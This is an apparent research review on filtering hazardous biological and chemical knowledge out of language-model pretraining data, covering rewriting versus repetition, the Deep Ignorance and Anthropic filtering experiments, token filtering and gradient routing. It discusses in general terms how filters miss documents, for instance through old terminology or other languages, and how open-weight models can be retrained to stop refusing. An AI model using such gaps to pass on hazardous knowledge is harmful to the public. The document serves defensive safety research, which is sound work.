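A developer can also repeat a document's content without repeating its wording. A language model rewrites each document in several styles, for example as an encyclopedia entry or as questions and answers, and the new model trains on these versions. Rewriting is now done on a large scale. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a 2026 comparison of rewriting methods, the best method produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

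If a filter misses a hazardous paper and the developer rewrites it ten times, the model may train on each fact ten times, in different wording each time. Counting copies of the paper would not reveal this repetition.

### The Kimi K2 experiment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI rewrote some of the training text for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. (Kimi K2 is unrelated to K2-V2.) The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), explains that one epoch is not enough for a model to absorb a text full of facts, but that repeating the text risks overfitting.

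The team compared repetition with rewriting on text from Wikipedia. They trained an early checkpoint of the model in three ways and tested each version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one correct answer.

| Training text | Epochs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewriting | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritings | 1 | 28.94% |

In all three cases the model went through the content ten times. Ten rewritings beat ten repeats of the original by 5.2 percentage points. Rewriting the text once and repeating the result accounted for 3.6 of those points, and using ten different rewritings added the other 1.6. The single rewriting may have helped because it was clearer than the original or closer in style to the test, but the report doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also gives no margin of error.

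The gap might be larger for facts that appear in only one document. Wikipedia's facts also appear on many other web pages, so the checkpoint had probably already been trained on different wordings of some of them.

Moonshot AI used rewriting more sparingly in the actual training data. It extended the method to other large collections of factual text, but rewrote each collection at most twice. It also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated some from other languages into English.

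### Keeping the rewritings faithful

A rewriting model can introduce errors or leave things out, especially in a long document, because language models tend to write short answers. The Kimi K2 team therefore split each long document into segments, had the model rewrite them in order with the surrounding text as context, and joined the results. They then compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. The prompts asked for different styles and perspectives but told the model to keep to the facts. The Kimi K2 report still lists invented facts and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems of training on machine-written text.

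*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a newer method that rewards the rewriting model during training for staying faithful to the source, writing well, and producing text that helps the model trained on it.

A faithful rewriting can still leave out facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, applied two established rewriting methods to Wikipedia and checked which facts remained. The methods kept 73 and 77 percent of the facts overall, but only 61 and 67 percent in articles with a hundred facts or more. They often dropped entries from lists and tables, and they reduced exact dates to years. A laboratory protocol also contains many exact quantities, so ordinary rewriting might lose many of the details that make it dangerous, but the study tested only Wikipedia.

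Their own method avoids much of this loss. A language model first lists the individual facts in each article, then writes several short texts around each fact. These texts kept 85 percent of the facts overall and 82.5 percent in the densest articles. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of rewritten text. Its SimpleQA score rose from 3.6 percent to 4.0 with either of the older methods and to 5.6 with the new one. On another test, the new method's advantage was largest for people and things with rarely visited Wikipedia pages. If a developer applied such a method to scientific papers, the model might learn rare details that ordinary rewriting would drop.

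### Memorized facts that a model can't use

An experiment with invented people strongly supported the idea that varied wording helps a model use facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created 100,000 six-sentence biographies, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies alone, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of question about the other half.

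When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the start of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large still failed after training on each biography 1,350 times. The table shows how the smaller model did when the biographies varied.

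| Biographies for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could hardly predict the employer until the text reached the word just before it. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from earlier facts, such as the birth date and university, which are missing from a question that gives only the name. After training on five varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts before any of them appeared in the text, so the model had linked each fact directly to the name.

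Order mattered more than wording in this experiment. The Kimi K2 method rewrites segments in their original order, so it may miss part of the benefit. But unlike the facts in these biographies, the steps of a procedure in a scientific paper depend on each other, so a model needs to learn their order too.

Another result makes the contrast between repetition and rewriting less stark for real training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the first stage of training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 percent, even though each person had only one fixed biography. Web text contains plenty of questions and answers, so a model trained on it gets some of the same kind of training.

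They also added 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, though none of the added biographies were about them. General text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the added text had to resemble the biographies. Training data that includes a missed virology paper also includes many harmless biology papers, whose findings reappear in abstracts, reviews and textbooks. By analogy, those other papers might teach a model to use facts from the missed paper even if those facts appear in only one wording.

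### Storage and access

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of such facts a model can store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. They stored only slightly less when they saw one version of a biography 1,000 times than when they saw 1,000 versions once each, because with repetition they also used capacity to store the sentences themselves. Variety therefore mainly affected whether a model could use a fact to answer questions, rather than how much it stored.

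The number of exposures mattered much more when the facts were mixed with other text. With seven "junk" tokens for every useful token, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, the reduction was a factor of 1.3. Documents that filters miss make up a far smaller share of a real corpus than the useful text did here, so extra exposures, whether through repeats or rewritings, could help a model retain facts that other text would otherwise crowd out. These models were small and the text was artificial, so the factors may not carry over.

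### Rewriting at scale

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compares repeating real documents with rewriting them. The researchers further trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on documents that answer two sets of questions, one about obscure facts from Wikipedia and the other about facts from company financial reports. They generated about 4 billion words with each rewriting method.

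In a method called Active Reading, a language model first proposes strategies for studying a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to known ones. It then uses each strategy to write new training text.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
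| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |

Paraphrases raised the scores more than twice as much as repeats did, but adding more of them soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to reword one document. On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did nearly as well as the original model did when given the relevant document with the question (65.9 percent). Some of the gain from question-and-answer text may come from its resemblance to the test.

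Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to 6 million Wikipedia articles and generated a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. Wang and colleagues put the median article at 612 tokens. Rewriting a paper that the filters missed ten times would be a much weaker treatment.

Before reaching that scale, they found that adding other rewritten articles made the model worse at the original questions. A higher learning rate and more general text brought accuracy back to its earlier level, even though the relevant documents' share of the training text fell from 80 to 2.5 percent. The number of training steps on those documents stayed the same. This result favors count in the disagreement over whether count or share matters more, at least with thousands of steps on the same material.

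Rewriting documents doesn't necessarily replace repeating them. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewritings of each document. The rewritings lowered held-out loss as much as 48% more original text would have, and the gains then leveled off. With more rewritings, the best runs also made more passes over the original documents. If a filter missed a hazardous paper, such a run would train on the original wording more times, as well as on the rewritings. The study measured only loss and general test scores.

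### Rewriting a document the filter missed

These experiments suggest that a hazardous document missed by filters may teach a model more if a developer rewrites it ten times than if the developer repeats it ten times, although none of them tested this. The Kimi K2 and Meta results support the inference for ordinary facts, and the biography experiments suggest a reason. The Hubble results also give some support, since reworded biographies helped the larger model answer questions that gave only a name. Tests for verbatim copying could miss the effect entirely.

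The size of the effect is much less certain. Based on Kimi K2, it could be a few percentage points, and it might be smaller for a developer who rewrites each source at most twice. Rewriting may also add little if related papers already supply the variety that makes facts usable. A careless rewrite can even lose the one temperature or concentration that a procedure depends on, whereas an exact repeat keeps it.

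### Filtering at the rewriting step

Rewriting also gives the developer another chance to catch hazardous documents. Unlike the first filter, which uses little compute, the rewriting model is a full language model that processes every word of each document it rewrites, so it might detect a dangerous method that the filter missed. The developer could instruct it to flag such documents or leave out the dangerous steps. Even without such instructions, a model with safety training might refuse to rewrite them.

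Some developers already use rewriting to make text safer. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Llama 3.1 rewrites harmful web text to explain its risks, as part of a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a language model to remove toxic content from text while keeping the useful information. But both methods address harmful or toxic text in general, and neither paper shows how much hazardous scientific detail remains after rewriting. In *Safety Pretraining*, a classifier had already scored the documents for safety, so a document wrongly scored as safe might not be rewritten to explain its risks.

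No published experiment appears to have compared rewritings with repeats of a missed hazardous scientific document, or counted how often a rewriting model refuses such a document or drops its dangerous details. Rewriting may not automatically protect against these documents. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a small model can do the rewriting because it doesn't need to know the facts, but such a model may also fail to recognize a hazard. A check for faithfulness could reject a version that omits the dangerous steps. And if the model refuses, the original document stays in the corpus unless the developer treats the refusal as a reason to remove it.

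A developer could also run the hazard filter again on the rewritten text. A paper that escaped because it uses an old name for an organism might get the modern name in one of its rewritings, and a translation into English could expose a paper that an English word list missed. Suppose the filter has a 30 percent chance of catching each rewriting of a missed paper, and the developer removes the original and all its versions if the filter catches any one of them. If the chances were independent, ten rewritings would raise the chance of removal to

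1 − 0.7^10 = 97 percent.

In practice they would not be independent, because every version describes the same work, so the true figure would be lower. The same rule would also remove more harmless papers. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each version, the developer would lose up to 10 percent of the harmless papers, which it considered valuable enough to rewrite ten times.

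## Deep Ignorance: a biology filter and the documents it let through

The planting experiments used harmless stand-ins for hazardous papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a real hazard filter over a large corpus and tested the resulting models' knowledge. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford collaborated on the work.

Deep Ignorance trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of deduplicated DCLM web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing data. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others differed from it only in the filtering. The method was meant for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can easily retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but this helps them little if the model never learned the answers.

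### The word list and the classifier

The team started with 24,453 papers that experts had labeled as covering the dangerous topic and 66,360 papers on other biology. A language model went through 15,231 of the on-topic papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The team kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its uses were in on-topic papers. That left 6,178 terms, many of them common biomedical vocabulary.

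The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two listed terms, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The weak filter works the same way during pretraining. In annealing, it sends the flagged documents to a classifier and removes only those that score above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is so low that a flagged document stays only if the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless. The weak filter removed 4.96 percent of the annealing documents.

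Some of these removals were mistakes. The weak filter discarded an article about a canceled basketball tournament and a news story about oil prices, apparently because both mention the COVID-19 pandemic. But even the strong filter, which removed nearly a tenth of the text, had little effect on general test scores, so EleutherAI thinks filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

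### Why the real recall may be below 98 percent

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten papers, the word list had 98.02 percent recall and 58.28 percent precision. With web documents added, recall was 98.21 percent and precision fell to 44.02 percent. These figures imply that the list also flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents in the larger set, many of which were biology papers.

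The recall figure probably overstates how well the filter works. About nine in ten of the on-topic test documents are papers from the collection the listed terms came from, or rewritings of those papers as articles, lectures and exams. The team added the rewritings for variety, but it told the rewriting model to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures, so most of the listed terms would still be there.

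The remaining tenth are web documents that a language model had labeled as on topic. The team took them from documents that the word list had already flagged, so the list would catch nearly all of them. The published numbers are consistent with this, since a recall of 98.02 percent on 9,782 documents and perfect recall on the other 1,027 give an overall recall of 98.21 percent.

The test therefore gives almost no information about a forum post that describes a technique in everyday words, or about a document in another language. Suppose half of the hazardous documents in a corpus are papers, and the list catches 98 percent of those but only 80 percent of the rest. The filter would then miss 11 in 100 hazardous documents instead of 2. EleutherAI acknowledges that the labeled documents are almost all scientific papers. It never measured recall on the training text itself, because labeling enough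 of that text would have been too much work. Instead, it inferred from the filtered models' low scores that recall was high enough.

One can still roughly estimate how many documents the word list missed. The team also made an "extra weak" filter by raising the classifier's threshold to 0.5, which removed 0.94 percent of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. If those are roughly the on-topic documents that the list catches, then at 98 percent recall it missed about 80,000 others. At the corpus's average length, the missed documents would total 96 million tokens, or 0.02 percent of the pretraining text. If recall were 90 percent, the list would have missed about 430,000 documents.

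### Where missed documents gain weight

The annealing stage gave scientific text much more weight. Academic text made up 30.3 percent of the mix, with 22.9 percent from a collection of scientific papers and nearly all the rest from Wikipedia. The team included this much science so that the unfiltered model would do well on the biology test and the effect of filtering would be easier to see. Any paper the filter missed in this mix came late in training, when models seem to retain text best. But the documents in the paper collection average only 368 tokens, so many are probably abstracts, which seldom give the steps and quantities of a procedure.

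Filtering also left less text to train on. To match the unfiltered model's 550 billion training tokens, the filtered models went through their text slightly more than once. If the removed documents were of average length, removing 8.42 percent of them calls for

1 / (1 − 0.0842) = 1.09 passes,

so about one missed document in eleven got a second exposure.

The weak filter also changed the annealing mix in a way that could amplify its mistakes. To keep the amount of science about the same, the team replaced the documents that the classifier removed with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. These approved documents had made up 4.40 percent of the annealing mix (9.36 − 4.96), and the replacements raised their share to about 9.4 percent. If the replacements came from the same mix, each approved document appeared 2.1 times on average.

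Any hazardous document that the classifier wrongly approved belongs to this group. A document with two or more listed terms is far more likely to be on topic than one without, so misses are probably more common here than in the rest of the mix. The classifier's low threshold limits the number of misses. If its scores were accurate probabilities, at most about 1 percent of the approved documents would be on topic, or about 41,000 of 3.9 million.

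### A harmless test

To test what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover background knowledge that is harmless by itself but that someone working on the dangerous topic would need. Researchers can therefore publish the questions and the results, but a high score also doesn't show that a model could help anyone do harm. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25 percent on average.

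A model can beat 25 percent without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The team showed three other language models the answers without the questions, and each scored between 50 and 55 percent. The team then removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, leaving 868 "robust" questions.

The team also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model is never shown the four answers together, so it can't compare them and eliminate the odd ones. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer after the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

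The table shows results for the unfiltered model, the two main filters, and a model filtered with the classifier in both stages. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
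| Chance level | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the cloze questions. On multiple choice, their lead over chance was about half the unfiltered model's. To check whether filtering had just made the models less familiar with the format, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 100,000 harmless multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

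These conditions favor the filter because its word list and the test questions come from papers in the same collection. The test therefore mostly covers the knowledge that the list was best able to remove.

### Looking for a trace of the missed documents

If the weak-filter model learned from the documents that the classifier wrongly approved, it should score higher than the strong-filter model. It scored 2.3 points higher on the cloze questions, a difference of 25 questions, but 1.4 points lower on robust multiple choice, a difference of 12 questions. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points, so neither difference is strong evidence. The model with the classifier in both stages trained on far more of the approved documents. If the missed documents had an influence, this model would tend to have a higher cloze score than the weak-filter model, but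 its score was lower.

The gap between the two filtered models is larger on the 405 questions that the team had set aside as guessable. The unfiltered model answered 73.3 percent correctly, the weak-filter model 56.8 percent and the strong-filter model 49.1 percent. The filtered models differ by 7.7 points, or 31 questions, which is less likely to be due to chance. The weak-filter model may have learned something from documents the filter missed, but it also trained on a larger amount of harmless biology, which could have made it better at picking the answer that sounds right.

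Another experiment by the team makes the second explanation more plausible. The researchers had a language model rewrite the on-topic papers to include false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They expected scores to fall, but on most of their tests scores were more likely to rise. Text that sounds like biology can apparently improve a model's score on these tests without teaching it correct facts.

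The extra weak filter would make a better comparison because it let through many more documents that the classifier rated as possibly hazardous. EleutherAI marks the results for the model trained with this filter as not included in the paper, but it has released the model, so other researchers could run the test.

### Why training for one epoch can't settle the matter

The filtered models saw most missed documents only once. In the Hubble experiments, one copy of a book passage left no clear sign in an 8-billion-parameter model, but 16 copies did. One would therefore expect missed documents to have little effect at 1.09 passes, whether or not repetition makes them dangerous. Telling these possibilities apart would require training a model on the same filtered text for more epochs.

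The test is also too coarse to detect what a model learns from a few missed documents. If each answer appears in exactly one paper and the filter misses 2 percent of the papers, about 17 of the 868 robust questions would depend on a missed paper. Even if the model learned those papers perfectly, it would answer only about 13 more questions correctly than by guessing, which would raise its score by 1.5 points, about as much as the standard error. If the same facts appear in several papers, a few missed papers could affect more questions, and the model could learn each fact even if the filter missed fewer of those papers.

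The comparison between filters has other weaknesses. The strong and weak filters differ both in how many hazardous documents they miss and in how much harmless biology they leave in the training data, so a difference in scores could come from either. The team trained only one model with each filter, so it cannot tell how much scores would vary between repeated runs. Experiments with deliberate labeling errors, such as those in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), come closer to isolating the effect of missed documents because the researchers control the errors.

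The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge, which gives a rough idea of how much hazardous text that takes. It trained the filtered models further on the on-topic papers, for two passes and 305 million tokens in total, with no other text in between. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. This training used about three times as much text as the estimated 96 million tokens of missed documents. A single pass over those documents, scattered through 500 billion tokens, would probably restore much less, though several epochs would bring the total closer to 305 million.

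A smaller experiment suggests that some effects of filtering disappear much sooner. *DETER* (2026) uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, or about ten full papers, to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. Those papers can't contain all the medicine that the filter removed, so this token count is a poor guide to how much text a filter would have to miss for the model to regain usable knowledge.

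### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with that text and one without. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool of documents, so they could match the size of the unfiltered one without repeating text to make up the difference.

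Deep Ignorance had no labeled documents for testing its classifiers, so it used a language model to write some. The harmless documents were the model's answers to school and college science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version without safety training. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions. It had an F1 score of 0.96, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94 and was used to scan the corpus, because running the large model on all of it was too expensive.

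The two-step filter, which added the large model as a second step, slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous topics instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier that does well on a convenient test set can evidently do badly on a real corpus, so EleutherAI's 98 percent recall also calls for caution.

The small classifier alone worked better. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chance is again 25 percent, so the reduction relative to the unfiltered model's lead over chance is

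(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33 percent.

If both scores were at the edges of their margins of error, the reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, but the results for mathematics were noisy.

Two thirds of the lead over chance remained after filtering. Hazardous documents that the filter missed, general knowledge of chemistry and biology, or guessing from the wording of the answers could each explain some of it. If picking the longest answer works as well on Anthropic's questions as it does on WMDP-Bio, a model that always did so would outscore both Anthropic models. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it didn't test what happens when a filtered corpus is repeated.

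In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien described Anthropic's results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Measured the same way as Anthropic's results, accuracy above chance on all 1,273 biology questions fell by 46 percent with the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* and by 42 percent with the weak one. The two studies used different models and covered different hazards, so the remaining difference in their results is weak evidence of which study's filter was better.

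### Is filtering worthwhile?

In 2026 an Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against misuse explained publicly why the company doesn't rely on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The employee granted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't help with an attack even if someone tricks it into ignoring its rules or steals its parameters. But removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on the model's abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and would probably have worked only by removing so much chemistry and biology that the model would be much less useful to scientists. The employee also expects filtering to matter less as models learn to look things up for themselves. Anthropic prefers to screen users' requests and the model's answers with separate classifiers, which it can update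 when someone finds a way around them.

A *Deep Ignorance* co-author replied that this was too little evidence to rule out filtering. The employee hadn't said how elaborate the filters were, which tests Anthropic used, or whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The co-author also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the documents it removed with harmless ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, extra general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The co-author suggested training a filtered model for the general public, then training a copy of it on the removed text for registered biologists. The co-author added that developers of open-weight models have more reason to filter because they can't screen what people do with a model after release.

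The *Deep Ignorance* results partly support both sides. The author described the filtered model's score as near random. That is true of the cloze questions, but on multiple choice the model still scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered one. EleutherAI also confirmed the employee's concern about looking things up. When the researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This makes filtering much less valuable to a developer of a closed model with web search. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also give it documents, but they have to find the right ones first.

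The small effect of narrow filtering could mean that the filters missed too many documents, or that the model inferred the answers from general biology. Catching more documents would help only in the first case. An experiment on protein models suggests that models can learn a good deal from related harmless data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out the viral sequences. They identified these from a taxonomy database, which is much more reliable than searching web pages for suspicious words. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99 percent as much on other proteins.

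The gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models widened with size, which suggests that larger models don't make filtering useless by getting better at inferring what was removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the same trend for language models trained with medicine filtered out. But Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training on the removed sequences, for less than 80 dollars in computing time even for the largest model. Filtering is therefore of limited use against someone who already has the data and knows how to train a model.

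Anthropic has since studied an alternative to filtering, which its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text labeled as virology, only the virology neurons change, and the developer can delete them afterward. Deleting them worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its released models. Like filtering, the method depends on labels. If the labeling misses a virology paper, the rest of the network trains on it like any other text.

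## Experiments that leave mislabelled data in the training set

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* missed an unknown number of hazardous documents. Other researchers avoid this problem by choosing a harmless topic as a stand-in, labeling the documents as accurately as they can, and then deliberately adding errors to the labels.

In early 2026, Rathi and Radford did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine without harming how well they learned neighboring subjects such as biology.

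### Compute slowdown

A document filter drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter keeps the document but leaves its medical tokens out of the loss, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to predict them. Another version of the token filter also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Token filtering suits medicine because medical text is widespread. Only about 23 percent of the documents in the training corpus, FineWeb-Edu, had no medical tokens. In the documents that the classifier labeled as medical, about half of the tokens were not medical.

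Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical papers and converted it into computing power. If a filtered model used C operations, and an unfiltered model would have needed only C_b operations to reach the same medical loss, then

compute slowdown = C / C_b

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the model's size. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion / √30, or roughly 330 million, parameters. For token removal, the equivalent is about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the series. The figure of 7,000 probably comes from extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest trained model, and it is less certain than the figure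 of 30.

On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with document or token filtering scored near chance. Their free-form answers differed more. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food and the toxin. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but listed the wrong bacteria, and a token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

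The document-filtered model may have learned some of its medical knowledge from short passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

### The first errors cost the most

To find out how much labeling errors matter, they took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with probability r, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. For each value of r, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. A label ends up right if the classifier was right and nobody flipped it, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it, so the final error rate is

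1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent, and flipping half of them makes the labels random.

The first errors added reduced the slowdown sharply, and later ones had less and less effect. The relationship was roughly a power law, so each doubling of the error rate, such as from 11 to 22 percent or from 22 to 44 percent, would divide the slowdown by about the same factor.

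If the same law held at lower error rates, the last few errors would do the most damage, which would be a problem for a filter like EleutherAI's, with its estimated recall of 98 percent. But the experiment did not test error rates below 11 percent, and its errors differ from missed documents in other ways. The flips also removed harmless tokens, and they scattered the missed medical tokens across the whole corpus, whereas a document filter misses a few whole documents. A whole document keeps the steps of a procedure together, so it may teach the procedure better than the same number of scattered tokens would.

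Real filters also don't make their mistakes at random. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes random label noise, which earlier experiments used, from systematic blind spots. Random errors leave a thin sample of hazardous documents on every subtopic, but an English word list might miss every description of a technique that researchers write about mainly in another language. Repeating the training data would then give the model many passes over a fairly complete account of the technique.

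Rathi and Radford also ran an experiment with more realistic errors. They filtered the corpus with six classifiers of increasing accuracy, each set to remove exactly 20 percent of the tokens. The more accurate classifiers generally suppressed medicine more for the same damage to other subjects. So the errors that classifiers make on their own also weaken a filter, although this test doesn't measure how much harm each missed document does.

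Errors in training labels can also carry over to the classifier trained on them. When a model with 13 million parameters supplied the labels, a larger token classifier became more accurate than its teacher, but a larger document classifier became less accurate. The document result is relevant here because the hazard filters in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's experiment both worked on whole documents.

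### A stricter threshold

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes anything faintly suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between a few percent and half of all tokens. The strictest filters removed nearly all of the medical text and a lot of harmless text. With enough computing power, strict filtering gave the best combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, because a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. At any one model size, though, stricter filtering made the models worse at everything, including the subjects the developer wanted to keep.

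A stricter threshold has even greater drawbacks when text is scarce. A developer who removes half of the corpus has to go through the rest twice to train on the same number of tokens. The model then sees each document that the filter still misses twice as often, so the stricter threshold reduces total exposures to missed documents only if it cuts their number by more than half.

That trade-off did not arise for any of these models, because FineWeb-Edu is far larger than the amount of data they needed. They trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 36 billion tokens for the largest model. The paper does not report repeating any data.

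One experiment varied when the models saw medical text. A filter that started after 40 percent of training was about ten times less effective than one that ran from the beginning, even though it masked medical tokens for the remaining 60 percent. In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, the models' memory of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. A model may easily forget the wording of one passage but keep a broad familiarity with a field. If so, early exposures to a missed paper could add more to a model's knowledge of the general subject than to its recall of the exact quantities in the paper.

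### Will larger models learn from what slips through?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. Large enough models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past a filter, or from examples they find with a search tool. They call this U-shaped scaling and want researchers to test for it in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

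The two statements are compatible, partly because the slowdown is a relative measure. Suppose the medical loss falls in proportion to C^−α without a filter and to C^−β with one. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown grows with computing power as long as β is smaller than α, as it was in these experiments. But β was still positive, meaning the filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't mean that a large filtered model knows less medicine than a small one, or that any model stays below a dangerous level of knowledge.

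For the trend to reverse, the filtered curve would have to become steeper than the unfiltered one. This is plausible because larger models memorize a text from fewer copies. There was no sign of this up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on more text and so on more of the medical tokens that the filter had missed. However, most of those tokens appeared only once in their training. A reversal seems most likely when a very large model trains on the same missed document many times, which these runs did not test.

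### Steering a topic into removable parameters

If no filter can catch everything, a developer might try to control which part of the model the missed text affects. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a variant of the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which also underlies the removable neurons of Roland and colleagues. In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 units in each feedforward layer for the unwanted topic.

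Here too, text labeled as on topic changes only the reserved parameters, which the developer deletes after training. When a text is confidently labeled as harmless, the algorithm switches off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled text, including any on-topic text the classifier missed, changes the whole network as usual.

Once labeled examples have stored a topic in the reserved parameters, the model relies on those parameters whenever it reads about the topic, so the hope is that missed texts will mostly change them too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by running on-topic and other text through a trained model without telling the algorithm which was which. On-topic text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than other text did. It produced only slightly smaller relative changes in the rest of the network,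 so the size of the changes can't fully explain why the method works.

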